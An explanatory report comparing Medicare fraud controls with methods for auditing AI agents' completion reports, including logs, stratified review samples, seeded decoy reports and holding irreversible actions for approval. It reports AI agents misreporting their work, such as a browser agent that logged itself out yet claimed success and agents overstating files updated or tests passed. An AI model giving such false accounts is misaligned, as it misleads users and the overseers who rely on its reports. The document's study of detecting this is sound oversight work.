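| Who received it | The file, account or database that the call acted on |
| Who provided it | The agent or subagent that made the call |
| Location | The system the agent worked in, such as a test copy or the live site |
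| Date, start and end times | Times from the software's clock |

The location matters because an agent can do real work in the wrong place. It might update a test copy of a customer database and report that it updated the live one. A log that records only the command would support that false report.

Colorado's other problems also have equivalents in AI agents' work. If a checker only looks for a test command run on the right day, it will accept a run of 12 tests as support for a report that all 200 passed. If all subagents share one login, the log can't show which of them did the work. The software should also mark any entry added or changed later, so that a reviewer can find the agents or teams with the most late entries.

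Logs raise privacy problems too. If an agent handles email, its log may contain the messages, including those from people who never agreed to an audit. A company can limit the harm by restricting who may read the logs and deleting them after a fixed period.

Querying the affected database is like asking a patient whether a visit took place. If an agent reports that it refunded a customer, the payment system should contain the refund. The person or program making the query should use a separate login and get the result directly, not through the agent. Database records are more reliable than most patients' memories, but a query checks only what it covers. If the agent refunded the right customer and two others by mistake, a query about the right customer won't reveal the error. The refund alone also doesn't prove that the agent made it, since a colleague could have issued it earlier.

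### The agent that logged itself out

A user asked a browser agent to log in to a practice website. The agent typed the username and password and clicked the Login button. A Logout link replaced the Login link, and the agent correctly took this as a sign that the login had worked. Then it clicked the Logout link. The Login link reappeared, and the agent reported a successful login, citing the Login link as evidence.

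No error message appeared. A checker that searched the log only for a successful login would find a real one and accept the report. Reading the log through to the last click, or looking at the page after the agent stopped, would show that the agent had undone its work.

Checking the page is simpler, but the checker has to look in the agent's own browser session. A new browser would show the Login link even if the agent had logged in successfully. The checker also has to look promptly, because many websites log users out after a while. Deciding before the run what will count as success, in this case a visible Logout link, keeps the agent's explanation from influencing the verdict.

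### Attendance and good work

Electronic visit verification (EVV) can show that an attendant was present, but not that she provided good care. Newsday quotes a TikTok post about being paid $25 an hour to watch a grandmother when "all we do is take naps together". The EVV record of such a visit would show no problem. In Colorado, patients who hire their own attendants have a plan that lists the help they need. HHS OIG examined 50 claim lines for such patients, and none of the timesheets specified which tasks the attendant had done.

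A log has the same limits. OverclaimBench used logs to show that agents had not opened files, but a log can't show that an agent understood a file it did open. To test understanding, a reviewer can ask about a detail that appears in only one part of the file, or see whether the agent finds a known error. A log also can't show that the work was good. An agent can open every relevant file, run every test and still write a program that is slow, insecure or not what the user wanted, so somebody has to examine the program itself.

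### What users complain about

An agent's users can also be witnesses to what it did. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026. An AI classifier found 6,623 cases, in 4,367 posts, in which an agent had carried out a task in a way the user did not expect. In 679 of these cases (10.3 percent), the agent had misreported what it did. One user discovered that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so.

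The most common complaint, at 15.4 percent, was that an agent kept running without making progress. Users notice this easily because they are waiting and often paying. A false report can go unnoticed for weeks, so complaints probably understate how often false reports happen. The classifier also missed many failures. On posts that two of the researchers had labelled, 95 percent of its identifications were correct, but it found only 66 percent of the failures.

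Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users. They first asked each to recall a failure, then showed them short scenarios and asked whether they had experienced anything similar. Only 36 of the 73 recalled a specific failure. Excessive flattery or apology was one of the most familiar types, experienced by 13 of the 16 people who rated it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Across the 23 types of failure, how often users recognised a type from the scenarios was almost uncorrelated with how often users recalled it (rank correlation −0.06) or how often people posted about it on Reddit (0.03). Complaints are therefore useful for finding kinds of failure, but not for estimating how often each happens.

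Users also judged the more severe failures to be harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61. False reports of completed work were among the failures they considered both severe and hard to notice. These are opinions about scenarios, and only 14 to 17 people rated each type. People who had experienced a failure rated it less severe and easier to notice than people who thought it plausible but had not experienced it. This could be because familiarity makes a failure less alarming, or because people know only about the failures they noticed.

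### When the seller keeps the only meter

The amount of text an agent received can expose a false report of having read a long document, but that figure usually comes from the vendor's bill. Vendors charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of one. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and vendors charge for it without showing it in full. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o4-mini used 2,950 output tokens to solve a short problem, and 2,624 of them were hidden. If the vendor overstated the hidden part by 30 percent, the charge for output would rise by 27 percent, and the user would see the same answer.

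Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, describe two ways a vendor could overcharge. It could report more tokens than the model used, or run a cheaper model than the one the user is paying for. These correspond closely to phantom services and upcoding. Leaving out charges for tools, their formula for the vendor's extra profit is:

extra profit = (tokens reported × value of promised model) − (tokens used × value of model used)

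Suppose a vendor reports 1.3 million tokens from a model priced at $10 per million, but used 1 million tokens from a model priced at $4 per million. It charges $13 for $4 of service. Of the $9 difference, $3 comes from the inflated count and $6 from the cheaper model. Sun and colleagues describe an incentive and an opportunity to do this, but do not accuse any particular vendor.

One proposed remedy is for the vendor to create a cryptographic fingerprint of the hidden text when it bills the user. An auditor could later ask to see parts of the text and confirm that the vendor had not changed them. Sun and colleagues propose building such records into a system with separate layers for running the model, storing the records securely and letting users check their bills, so that vendors don't have to reveal their methods. But a fingerprint can only show that a record hasn't changed since the vendor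 created the fingerprint. Wang and colleagues point out that such methods offer little assurance when the vendor controls the whole process.

Researchers have proposed estimating the number of hidden tokens from the question and the answer. This is a form of anomaly detection, much like estimating a doctor's hours from billing codes. They trained their estimator on DeepSeek models, whose visible reasoning gave them the true counts. In one test, the estimate was within 33 percent of the true count 64 percent of the time. That is too imprecise to dispute a single charge, although random errors should partly cancel out over thousands of requests. The estimator also needs sample data from the vendor, so the check still depends partly on the company being checked.

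A vendor can also report every token accurately but make the model write more than it needs to. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this from outside by sending pairs of related requests and comparing how the length of the answers changed. In laboratory tests on four models, the method had an average detection rate of 85.1 percent, with false alarms below 2 percent. It flagged 7 of 15 real services. If all 15 had been honest and the false-alarm rate had stayed at 2 percent, the expected number of flags would have been 0.3.

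But a flag doesn't prove that a vendor intended to overcharge, because Chen and colleagues count any undisclosed change that lengthens answers, even one made to improve them. Unnecessary medical care raises the same difficulty.

Who controls the meter also affects how far a user can trust an execution log. If a company rents an agent that runs entirely on the vendor's computers, the vendor controls the agent, the log and the bill, so the log is not an independent record. If the company runs the agent's software on its own machines and calls only the model from the vendor, it can record every tool call itself. It then has its own evidence of what the agent did, though it still depends on the vendor for the hidden token count.

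## Catheters and ambulance rides: checking before payment or recovering afterwards

Independent records can expose a service that never took place, but if the payer checks them only after paying, the money may be gone. Medicare has tried checking both before and after paying. It withheld more than $4 billion that it was about to pay to a network of catheter suppliers. For ambulance rides to dialysis, it first relied on suing dishonest companies, then began asking for evidence in advance.

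### Operation Gold Rush

In June 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against 19 people in its largest health care fraud case to date by amount lost. The announcement, CMS's *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 324 Defendants Charged* (2025), alleges that an organisation run from abroad used the stolen identities of more than a million Americans to bill Medicare $10.6 billion for urinary catheters and other equipment.

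According to the IRS's *Eleven defendants indicted in multibillion health care fraud scheme* (2025), the organisation bought dozens of supply companies that could already bill Medicare, and it paid foreign nationals and others to pose as the owners. When law enforcement shut a company down, the organisation acquired another. The Spokesman-Review reports that the suppliers submitted claims for more than 1 billion catheters from late 2022 on, and that one official doubted the United States could make that many so quickly. A single claim could name a real patient and an enrolled supplier, so checking claims one at a time would reveal little. The Justice Department's data analysts and their partners detected the scheme from billing patterns.

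| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Billed to Medicare | $10.6 billion |
| Due to be paid by Medicare | $4.45 billion |
| Held back by Medicare | $4.41 billion |
| Paid by Medicare | $41 million |
| Paid by supplemental insurers | About $900 million |
| Seized by law enforcement so far | $27.7 million |

Medicare paid less than 1 percent of what it was due to pay. Supplemental insurers, private companies that cover the patient's share of a Medicare bill, paid about 22 times as much as Medicare. That share is usually 20 percent, so it would have been about $1.1 billion on these claims. The supplemental insurers therefore seem to have paid most of what they were asked for, presumably because the hold on Medicare's payments did not stop theirs.

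Very little of the money paid to the suppliers has been recovered. Law enforcement seized $27.7 million, about 3 percent of the $941 million total.

### The 2026 cases

A year later, prosecutors charged 455 people, including 90 doctors and other licensed professionals, over more than $6.5 billion in false claims, according to HHS-OIG's *2026 National Health Care Fraud Takedown* (2026). The 2025 total was $14.6 billion, but without Gold Rush it would have been about $4 billion. Investigators seized over $182 million in cash and other assets in the 2026 cases.

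In September 2026, CMS barred 11 equipment suppliers from receiving payments from private Medicare plans because of $3.4 billion in suspected fraudulent billing (CMS, 2026). None of them had submitted a claim before 2025. One Florida supplier billed $6.1 million for catheters for 500 patients on 15 December 2025, and $12.3 million for 777 patients the next day. CMS suspended the payments before the supplier received them. Investigators also interviewed six people in whose names a Texas supplier had billed for braces and similar supports. All six said they had never heard of the company and did not need the equipment.

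Four of the 11 suppliers had already lost the right to bill traditional Medicare and had moved on to billing private plans. As in Gold Rush, stopping payments from one payer left other payers exposed. CMS had also frozen the enrolment of new equipment suppliers for six months, until 27 August, according to TechTarget's *Medical supply companies banned in $3.4B fraud takedown* (2026). Such a freeze does not stop suppliers that are already enrolled.

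Suspending payments can also hurt honest providers. CMS reports that in 2025 one of its teams suspended over $1.8 billion in payments to 249 providers and suppliers, and that CMS later revoked the billing rights of 127 of them. Some of the other 122 may still be under investigation, but any that did nothing wrong went without their money during the suspension.

### Ambulance rides to dialysis

Patients whose kidneys have failed usually go to a dialysis centre three times a week. Medicare pays for an ambulance only if the patient has no other safe way to travel, such as when they can't get out of bed. The base rate is now about $272 a ride, so a patient who rides both ways to every session brings an ambulance company about $85,000 a year, before mileage. Some companies drove patients who could walk, and prosecutors accused some of them of paying patients to ride. These rides count as unnecessary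 care rather than phantom services because they took place.

Eliason, League and colleagues found in *Ambulance Taxis* (2025) that Medicare spent $7.7 billion on 37.5 million non-emergency ambulance rides for dialysis between 2003 and 2017. The number of rides more than tripled from 2003 to 2014, while the number of patients with kidney failure grew by 54 percent.

In December 2014 Medicare introduced prior authorization for repeated ambulance rides in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and South Carolina. An ambulance company could either send evidence of the patient's medical need and get approval in advance, or have Medicare review its claims before paying. Medicare extended the rule to five more states and Washington, DC in 2016, and to the whole country by August 2022.

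Payments for these rides fell 79 percent between 2014 and 2024, according to MedPAC. That figure compares only the first and last years, so it also reflects other changes during the decade. For instance, since 2021 all dialysis patients have been able to join private Medicare plans, whose ambulance bills don't count towards traditional Medicare's spending.

### Prior authorization compared with prosecution

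The rule started at different times in different places, which let Eliason and colleagues separate its effect from such changes. They compared federal court districts where the rule had started with districts where it had not, before and after it took effect. They made the same comparison for districts where prosecutors had brought a first criminal or civil case over dialysis rides.

| Measure | Change in payments over the next two years |
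|---|---|
| Prior authorization | −68% |
| First criminal case in the district | −19% |
| First civil case in the district | No measurable change |

These estimates are imprecise. The standard errors imply a fall of anywhere from 36 to 84 percent for prior authorization, and a fall of about a fifth after a civil case is also possible. The gap between prior authorization and prosecution is still large. But the comparison measures the effect of one more lawsuit when companies already know they could be sued, so it can't show how much fraud there would be without any prosecutions.

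Eliason and colleagues explain the weakness of lawsuits with a simple model. A company gains from fraud when:

gain > P(criminal case) × criminal penalty + P(civil case) × civil penalty

The law sets the civil penalty at up to three times the stolen amount, but a company can't pay more than it has:

civil penalty = the smaller of (3 × revenue) and (assets)

An owner who spends the money as it comes in can keep assets close to zero, so a penalty of three times the revenue may be no worse than a much smaller one. A criminal penalty includes jail, which an owner can't avoid by being broke. This may be why criminal cases had some effect.

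Companies were also unlikely to be charged or sued. Of roughly 1,150 companies that may have provided fraudulent rides between 2007 and 2014, 28 faced criminal charges and 44 faced civil suits. In 27 cases with known outcomes, the government recovered an average of 51 percent of what it was owed. Eliason and colleagues estimated a fraudulent company's expected financial penalty at about $72,000, compared with $5.4 million in Medicare revenue for an average company that was sued. Ignoring the risk of jail, fraud would pay at any profit margin above about 1.4 percent.

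Prior authorization reduces the gain from fraud. Medicare rejected 65 percent of requests in 2015, and about a quarter of the companies stopped providing the rides. The rule was also cheap. CMS's chief actuary estimated that running it nationwide would cost $38.1 million in the first year and $28.6 million a year after that. Eliason and colleagues estimate that it saved more than $300 million in two years in the pilot states alone. A lawsuit costs the government $250,000 to $300,000.

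### Did patients miss dialysis?

A refused ride could have led a patient to miss treatment. Eliason and colleagues found no meaningful fall in dialysis sessions and could rule out a drop as small as 0.6 percent. Hospital stays did not rise, even among patients who had taken at least 100 ambulance rides before the rule. Patients who still rode were sicker than earlier riders, which suggests that Medicare was mostly refusing people who did not need an ambulance.

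The evidence on deaths is weaker. The estimated change was close to zero, but few patients die in any given month, so the margin of error includes a rise of up to about 15 percent in the monthly death rate. The steady number of dialysis sessions makes a rise that large unlikely.

Most patients who lost their ambulance rides evidently found another way to get to treatment. This limits how far the result applies, because a patient who is refused an operation has no similar substitute.

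### Home health agencies that earn lighter checks

Medicare's Review Choice programme for home health agencies, which send nurses and therapists to patients' homes, lets agencies earn their way out of full review. It began in Illinois in 2016 and now also covers Florida, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma and Texas. According to MedPAC, each agency starts by choosing to have all its claims reviewed either before it submits them or after Medicare pays. Most choose review before submission. An agency that chooses this option but submits a claim without review loses 25 percent of the payment.

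The earlier review delays the claim but not the care, because an agency can begin treating a patient before it asks for a decision. If it does, it risks treating someone for whom Medicare won't pay.

After six months, agencies that have followed the rules can switch to spot checks of 5 percent of their claims before payment, or to a review of a random sample afterwards. They can also stay with full review, which gives them more certainty about being paid.

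Payments for home health care have fallen during the programme, but MedPAC says the fall can't be attributed to the reviews because Medicare changed how it pays for home health care in the same period. Payments changed by only 4 percent under a similar programme for rehabilitation hospitals in Alabama and Pennsylvania. Neither programme can show whether providers behave differently once they reach the 5 percent checks. To find out, CMS could keep some randomly chosen compliant agencies under full review and compare them with those that move to the 5 percent checks.

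### WISeR: AI reviewers paid from the savings

In January 2026 Medicare began a six-year trial of prior authorization in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, covers services such as steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. Technology companies use AI to help review the requests and receive a share of the spending they avert. As with ambulances, if a doctor doesn't request authorization in advance, the claim is reviewed before payment.

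CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* sets out the safeguards. Software can approve a request on its own, but a qualified clinician must review every refusal. CMS audits the decisions and cuts the pay of companies that make inaccurate ones. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like at the company's expense. If the patient or doctor wins an appeal against a refusal, the company loses its payment for that refusal. Medicare's coverage rules have not changed.

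These safeguards are stronger than those in the early recovery audits, but they depend on someone contesting the refusal. GAO says the companies' pay is based on requests that "did not result in a paid claim". If a doctor gives up after a wrongful refusal, the company appears to be paid as though it had prevented waste, unless an audit finds the mistake.

Much of the early criticism concerns delay. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, by Cantwell, a Democratic senator who opposes the trial, reports that approvals at the University of Washington's hospitals took 15 to 20 days, when CMS's limit for routine requests is three. It also describes a 78-year-old man with severe back pain who waited over seven weeks for approval of an injection and could walk again after receiving it. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026)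 quotes a description of the trial as "horrendous". *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages of government records that include reports of harm to patients.

Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that CMS also found problems, and wrote to four of the six companies between January and March about backlogs, missing decision letters and questionable refusals. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a letter, some for as long as 23 days. The company there accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Another company blamed a rushed start. The letters don't establish that patients lost care they needed.

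The University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* summarises a comparison of the six pilot states with the rest of the country. In the first half of 2026, steroid injections for back pain fell 15 percent relative to other states, and use of the other services fell about 20 percent. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no significant change, so the pilot probably caused the declines. For injections, the effect shrank from about 21 percent in the first quarter to 9 percent in the second, perhaps because doctors learned what the reviewers wanted or because the companies cleared their backlogs.

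Health economists writing for the USC Schaeffer Center think the WISeR trial could save Medicare money. It probably will, but the ambulance study could not tell whether the care patients went without was wasteful or necessary. A delayed injection leaves a patient in pain, so the ambulance result is poor evidence for WISeR until somebody measures which kind of care patients lost.

### Which of an agent's actions to hold

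A company that uses AI agents also has to choose when to check their reports. Checking afterwards is enough if the company can undo the work. If it can't, someone should check before the action takes effect.

| Action | Can the company undo it? | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Edit to a separate copy of a program | Yes, by discarding the copy | Sample afterwards |
| Merge into the program that customers use | Often, but not the harm to customers in the meantime | Before the merge |
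| Deletion of a file with a backup | Yes, while the backup exists | Sample before the backup expires |
| Payment to an outside account | Rarely | Before the payment |
| Message to a customer | No | Before sending |

The home health reviews suggest holding only the agent's last step. The agent can write the program, prepare the payment or draft the message without waiting, and the software around it holds the result until a reviewer approves it. The reviewer should look at the result itself. For a payment, that means comparing the account number and amount with the original invoice.

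The hold also has to cover everything that depends on the action. Suppose a company holds an agent's refunds for review, but a second program reads the agent's completion report and immediately emails the customer that the money is on its way. That email is false, because the refund is still on hold. Gold Rush's supplemental insurers were in a similar position.

WISeR requires a person to review refusals because a wrongful refusal can harm a patient. For agents, wrongly approving an irreversible action is usually the more dangerous mistake. Software can safely send doubtful work back to the agent, because a mistaken rejection wastes only a few minutes. Large payments and messages to many customers should require a person's approval.

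### The cost of delay and the cost of harm

Holding every action would be expensive. A check before an action is worth its cost when:

p × d × L × (1 − r) > c + w

Here *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *d* is the share of wrong actions that the check catches, *L* is the loss from a wrong action, and *r* is the share of that loss the company could recover later. *c* is the cost of the check, and *w* is the cost of waiting.

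Suppose 2 percent of an agent's actions are wrong and a reviewer catches 80 percent of those. A check takes five minutes and costs $5, and the delay costs another $2. The check prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.8 = 1.6 cents for every dollar the company could permanently lose. The losses in the table are invented.

| Action | Loss if wrong | Recoverable later | Average loss prevented | Hold for a $7 check? |
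|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to a new supplier | $2,000 | 0% | $32.00 | Yes |
| Payment to a supplier that refunds mistakes | $2,000 | 90% | $3.20 | No |
| Refund to one customer | $100 | 0% | $1.60 | No |
| Wrong prices emailed to 5,000 customers | $5,000 | 0% | $80.00 | Yes |

The company should therefore hold unrecoverable payments above about $440 ($7 / 0.016) and sample the smaller ones afterwards. It can't get a wrong $100 refund back, but checking every refund of that size would cost more than the mistakes do. It should also hold any action that could cause a loss it would not survive, such as deleting its only customer database, however rare mistakes are, because an average is a poor guide to losses of that kind.

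For Medicare fraud, *r* is very low. Law enforcement has seized about 3 percent of the money paid out in Gold Rush, and an ambulance company's expected penalty was little more than 1 percent of its Medicare revenue. Checking claims before payment is easier to justify when so little money is recovered afterwards.

Delays grow quickly if reviewers can't keep up. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each action can check 96 in an eight-hour day. If the agents submit 120 a day, the queue grows by 24 a day and reaches 480 after 20 working days, about as many as in New Jersey's backlog. Each new action then waits five days, and the reviewer is under pressure to approve actions without checking them. Raising the threshold for holding payments would be better than letting that happen.

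### When an agent has earned lighter checks

A company could apply the Review Choice approach to an agent by checking all of its work at first, then 5 percent of it once the agent has a clean record. CMS plans something similar under WISeR. Doctors with a high approval rate would get a "gold card" that exempts them from review for a fixed period, after which CMS would re-evaluate them.

Such schemes rely on past behaviour to predict future behaviour. That is reasonable for a clinic, where the same people mostly do the same work each month. But a vendor can replace the model behind an agent overnight without changing the product's name, and the new model may report its work differently.

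Suppose a company's agent does 20 jobs a day, and an update raises its overclaim rate from 2 to 20 percent. If the company checks 5 percent of jobs, or one a day, it will take five days on average to find an overclaim. By then the agent will have made about 20. If the company checked every job after the update, it would probably find an overclaim on the first day.

Clinics and suppliers can change suddenly too. The companies in Gold Rush were already enrolled when the organisation bought them, and a good record under the old owners was no evidence about the new ones. Medicare requires providers to report a change of ownership, but these buyers hid who was in control.

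The company should therefore keep a separate record for each combination of model version, instructions and tools that an agent uses. When any of these changes, the company should return to full review until it has enough new evidence. For example, 59 clean reports in a row would rule out an overclaim rate above 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence, if the reviewer recognises every overclaim. At 20 jobs a day, that takes three days. The company should also ask the vendor to keep the model version fixed and give notice of changes. In case the vendor changes something without saying so, the company should give the agent the same test jobs every day and look for a sudden difference in the results.

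A good record should raise the limit above which an action is held for checking, but not remove it. If the chance of a wrong payment falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, the $7 check is worth making only for payments above about $4,400, up from about $440. It takes about 1,500 payments without a mistake to show that the rate is that low. After an update, the limit should go back to $440.

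## A worked audit plan for 10,000 agent reports

Suppose a company's coding agents file 10,000 completion reports a week. The company keeps the execution logs and can inspect the finished programs, but it can't have a person check every report. The numbers of flagged and false reports below are illustrative, and a report is "false" if it contains an overclaim.

### The order of checks

Software first compares every report with its log. If an agent reports that 200 tests passed, the software looks for the test command and its output, ignoring anything the agent wrote. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a similar checker for numbers in research papers written by AI agents. Its developers noticed that the checker was treating the paper's own text as evidence, so a number could be used as evidence for itself, and they excluded that text. They also tested the checker with decoys, numbers they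 knew were wrong, to measure how often it accepted them. The company could do the same by changing 200 to 207 in copies of some reports.

When the software finds a mismatch, it only flags the report, because a mismatch doesn't prove an overclaim. A test program may have reused saved results, for example. While the agents work, the software also holds payments, deletions and other irreversible actions until someone approves them.

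A detector then looks for suspicious reports among those that passed the comparison. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests examining runs with tool errors, runs that neared a length limit, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. Flagging more reports catches more false ones but takes more of the reviewers' time. Advani's text detector found 51 percent of false successes when it flagged 5 percent of runs, and 89 percent when it flagged 20 percent.

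Somebody also has to act on the detector's findings. Zhang, Wang and Lei (*Catching One in Five*, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. An AI judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 test conversations, but the software that passed or failed each conversation never read those notes and passed all 220. In one batch of 100 conversations that had all passed, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

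In this example, the comparison and the detector together flag 600 reports and leave 9,400 unflagged. The company picks 300 from each group at random for full human review. A reviewer reads the log, inspects the finished program, reruns its tests and marks the report as accurate, false or undetermined. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) has AI auditors judge research claims using three similar verdicts, and gives the auditors read-only access so they can't alter the evidence. For simplicity, the reviewers here mark every report as either accurate or false.

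Reviewers shouldn't know which reports the software flagged, because a flag could sway their verdict in a doubtful case. They should also judge each report as the agent first filed it, or later corrections would hide the overclaims.

### Combining the two samples

| Group | Reports | Reviewed | Found false | False rate | Estimated false reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 300 | 90 | 30% | 180 |
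| Unflagged | 9,400 | 300 | 3 | 1% | 94 |
| Total | 10,000 | 600 | 93 | | 274 |

The reviewers found 93 false reports among 600, or 15.5 percent. That is more than five times too high as an estimate for all 10,000, because half of the reviews went to a group that makes up only 6 percent of the reports. The company should instead weight each group's false rate by its share of all reports:

estimated rate = 0.06 × 0.30 + 0.94 × 0.01 = 0.0274, or 2.74%

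Each reviewed report in the flagged group represents 2 reports, and each one in the unflagged group represents about 31. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used the same weighting in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. They looked for flaws in tests of AI agents and aimed to have people check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each test.

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) shows that the weighted estimate is unbiased however unevenly the company divides its reviews among the groups, if it draws reports at random within each group and fixes the number of reviews in advance. If the company instead reviewed the 300 most suspicious flagged reports, it couldn't apply their 30 percent false rate to the other 300.

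The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one random draw to another, comes from adding the two groups' variances:

SE² = 0.06² × (0.30 × 0.70) / 300 + 0.94² × (0.01 × 0.99) / 300

SE² = 0.0000025 + 0.0000292

SE = 0.0056, or 0.56 percentage points

The usual 95 percent interval is therefore about 1.6 to 3.8 percent. More than 90 percent of the variance comes from the unflagged group, where the estimate is based on only three false reports. An exact calculation for 3 false reports in a sample of 300 gives a range of 0.2 to 2.9 percent for that group, or about 20 to 270 false reports.

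If the company reviewed only flagged reports, it would miss an estimated 94 of the 274 false ones, or 34 percent. Because of the uncertainty about the unflagged group, the true share could be between about 10 and 60 percent.

### Finding false reports or measuring them

The best way to divide the 600 reviews depends on whether the company mainly wants to find false reports or to measure how common they are.

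| Division of 600 reviews | Flagged | Unflagged | False reports found | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, ignoring flags | About 36 | About 564 | 16 | 0.67 points |
| In proportion to group size | 36 | 564 | 16 | 0.60 points |
| Half to each group | 300 | 300 | 93 | 0.56 points |
| Most precise | 136 | 464 | 45 | 0.49 points |

An equal split finds by far the most false reports and is still fairly precise. But Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a proportional split, because a disproportionate one can increase the error when a detector makes wrong predictions with high confidence. In this example, the proportional split would be more precise than the equal one if more than about 1.4 percent of unflagged reports were false.

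With time for another 300 reviews, the company could finish reviewing the flagged group. It would find about 90 more false reports, but the standard error would fall only from 0.56 to 0.54 points. Reviewing 300 unflagged reports instead would find about 3 more false ones and cut the standard error to 0.41. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which looks for pregnant women in police crash reports, examines every flagged report and a random sample of the rest, then adds the two counts. This approach would suit a company that wants to repair as much unfinished work as it can.

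### Testing the reviewers with seeded reports

The estimate of 274 assumes that reviewers recognise every false report they see. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), two people labelled each failed agent run and mostly agreed, but both worked from a draft by the same AI model, so they could have missed the same things. Seeding is a better test than agreement between reviewers. The company adds reports it knows to be false to the reviewers' queue and counts how many they miss.

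Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tried this at a breast cancer screening service. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones to the radiologists' ordinary work. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one sitting, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12 percent of the cancers. The two settings differed in more than how common cancers were, but laboratory experiments also show that people miss more targets when targets are rare.

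A reviewer who saw only unflagged reports would find about one false report in 100, so she might stop looking carefully. The company should therefore shuffle flagged and unflagged reports into one queue, in which 15.5 percent of reports are false. It should also be careful about what it tells reviewers about the error rate. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI model check short financial briefs containing nine figures each. When told that the error rate was a tenth of its true value, the model checked seven fewer figures per brief and let an error through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate.

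The easiest way to make a seed is to change a statement in an accurate report so that it no longer matches the log. Such errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the company should also use reports that passed an earlier review and later turned out to be false, much as Evans and colleagues included cancers that radiologists had originally missed. The company has to leave the seeds out of its estimate and keep any faulty code out of the live program.

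Suppose the company adds ten seeds a week for five weeks, and the reviewers catch 40 of the 50. If they catch real false reports at the same 80 percent rate, the corrected estimate is 274 / 0.8, or about 343 false reports (3.4 percent). With only fifty seeds, this is a rough estimate. The true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67 to 89 percent, so the corrected number could be between about 310 and 410, before allowing for the sampling error in the 274.

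Reviewers can also mark accurate reports as false. If they did this 1 percent of the time, they would wrongly mark 3 of 300 accurate reports, which is exactly how many false reports they found in the unflagged group. All 94 estimated false reports there could be the reviewers' mistakes. A standard formula, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to AI judges, corrects for both kinds of error:

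true rate = (observed rate − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)

Here *s* is the share of false reports that reviewers catch, and *a* is the share of accurate reports they wrongly mark as false. With *s* at 80 percent and *a* at 1 percent, the estimate is (0.0274 − 0.01) / 0.79, or 2.2 percent. It would be 3.4 percent if reviewers never marked accurate reports as false. Because such a small error rate changes the estimate this much, a second person should confirm every verdict of "false", which adds only 93 reviews a week.

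The company would still need human reviews if it applied this formula to the detector's flags, because the formula assumes that the detector's accuracy stays constant, and an update to the agents could change it. If the detector's false-alarm rate rose by one percentage point, the estimate would rise from 2.7 to 4.3 percent even if the agents' honesty hadn't changed. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the formula can't recover the true rate if a detector flags nothing, as in the coffee-ordering case.

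Seeds may also make reviewers more alert. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a rare letter T among similar shapes. The students found more of the Ts when the researchers added trials with a known T and gave feedback. With two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the added trials contained the matching kind. A company that seeds only false test results may therefore do little to help reviewers notice when an agent falsely claims to have read a file.

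### What each check costs

Published times for reading a log vary with the task and the care taken. *Counsel* (2026) reports about 20 minutes for a customer-service run and 30 minutes for a data-science coding run. *MAADBench* (2026) cites an earlier project in which the first reader took 35 minutes on average and four others spent 20 minutes each verifying the result. A model can read a log for less than 4 cents, according to *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026), but the models in that study described agents' behaviour rather than looking for overclaims.

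Rerunning tests takes little computing. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026), a paper on a project where agents maintain two programs, reports a total tooling cost of about 38 cents per accepted change, and running tests is only part of that. Some tests pass or fail by chance, so a reviewer may have to run them several times. The table assumes five minutes of a person's time.

Redoing the task is the slowest check. *GDPval* (2025) tested AI models on professional tasks from many occupations. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task themselves, by their own estimates, and 109 minutes to review a model's version.

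| Check | Time | Cost at an assumed $60 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the tests | 5 minutes (assumed) | $5 |
| Read a coding agent's log | 30 minutes | $30 |
| Read a log, with four people verifying | 115 minutes | $115 |
| Review the finished work in depth | 109 minutes | $109 |
| Redo the task | 404 minutes | $404 |

If reading the log and rerunning the tests takes 35 minutes per report, the 600 weekly reviews take 350 hours and cost $21,000. That requires almost nine full-time reviewers and works out to $2.10 for each report filed. Reviewing all 10,000 reports would cost $350,000, and redoing just the 600 sampled tasks would cost about $242,000.

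Finding a false report costs about $117 in the flagged group and $3,500 in the unflagged group. Reviewing every flagged report is therefore worthwhile if an undetected false report costs the company more than $117 on average. The main reason to review unflagged reports is to learn how many false ones the software misses.

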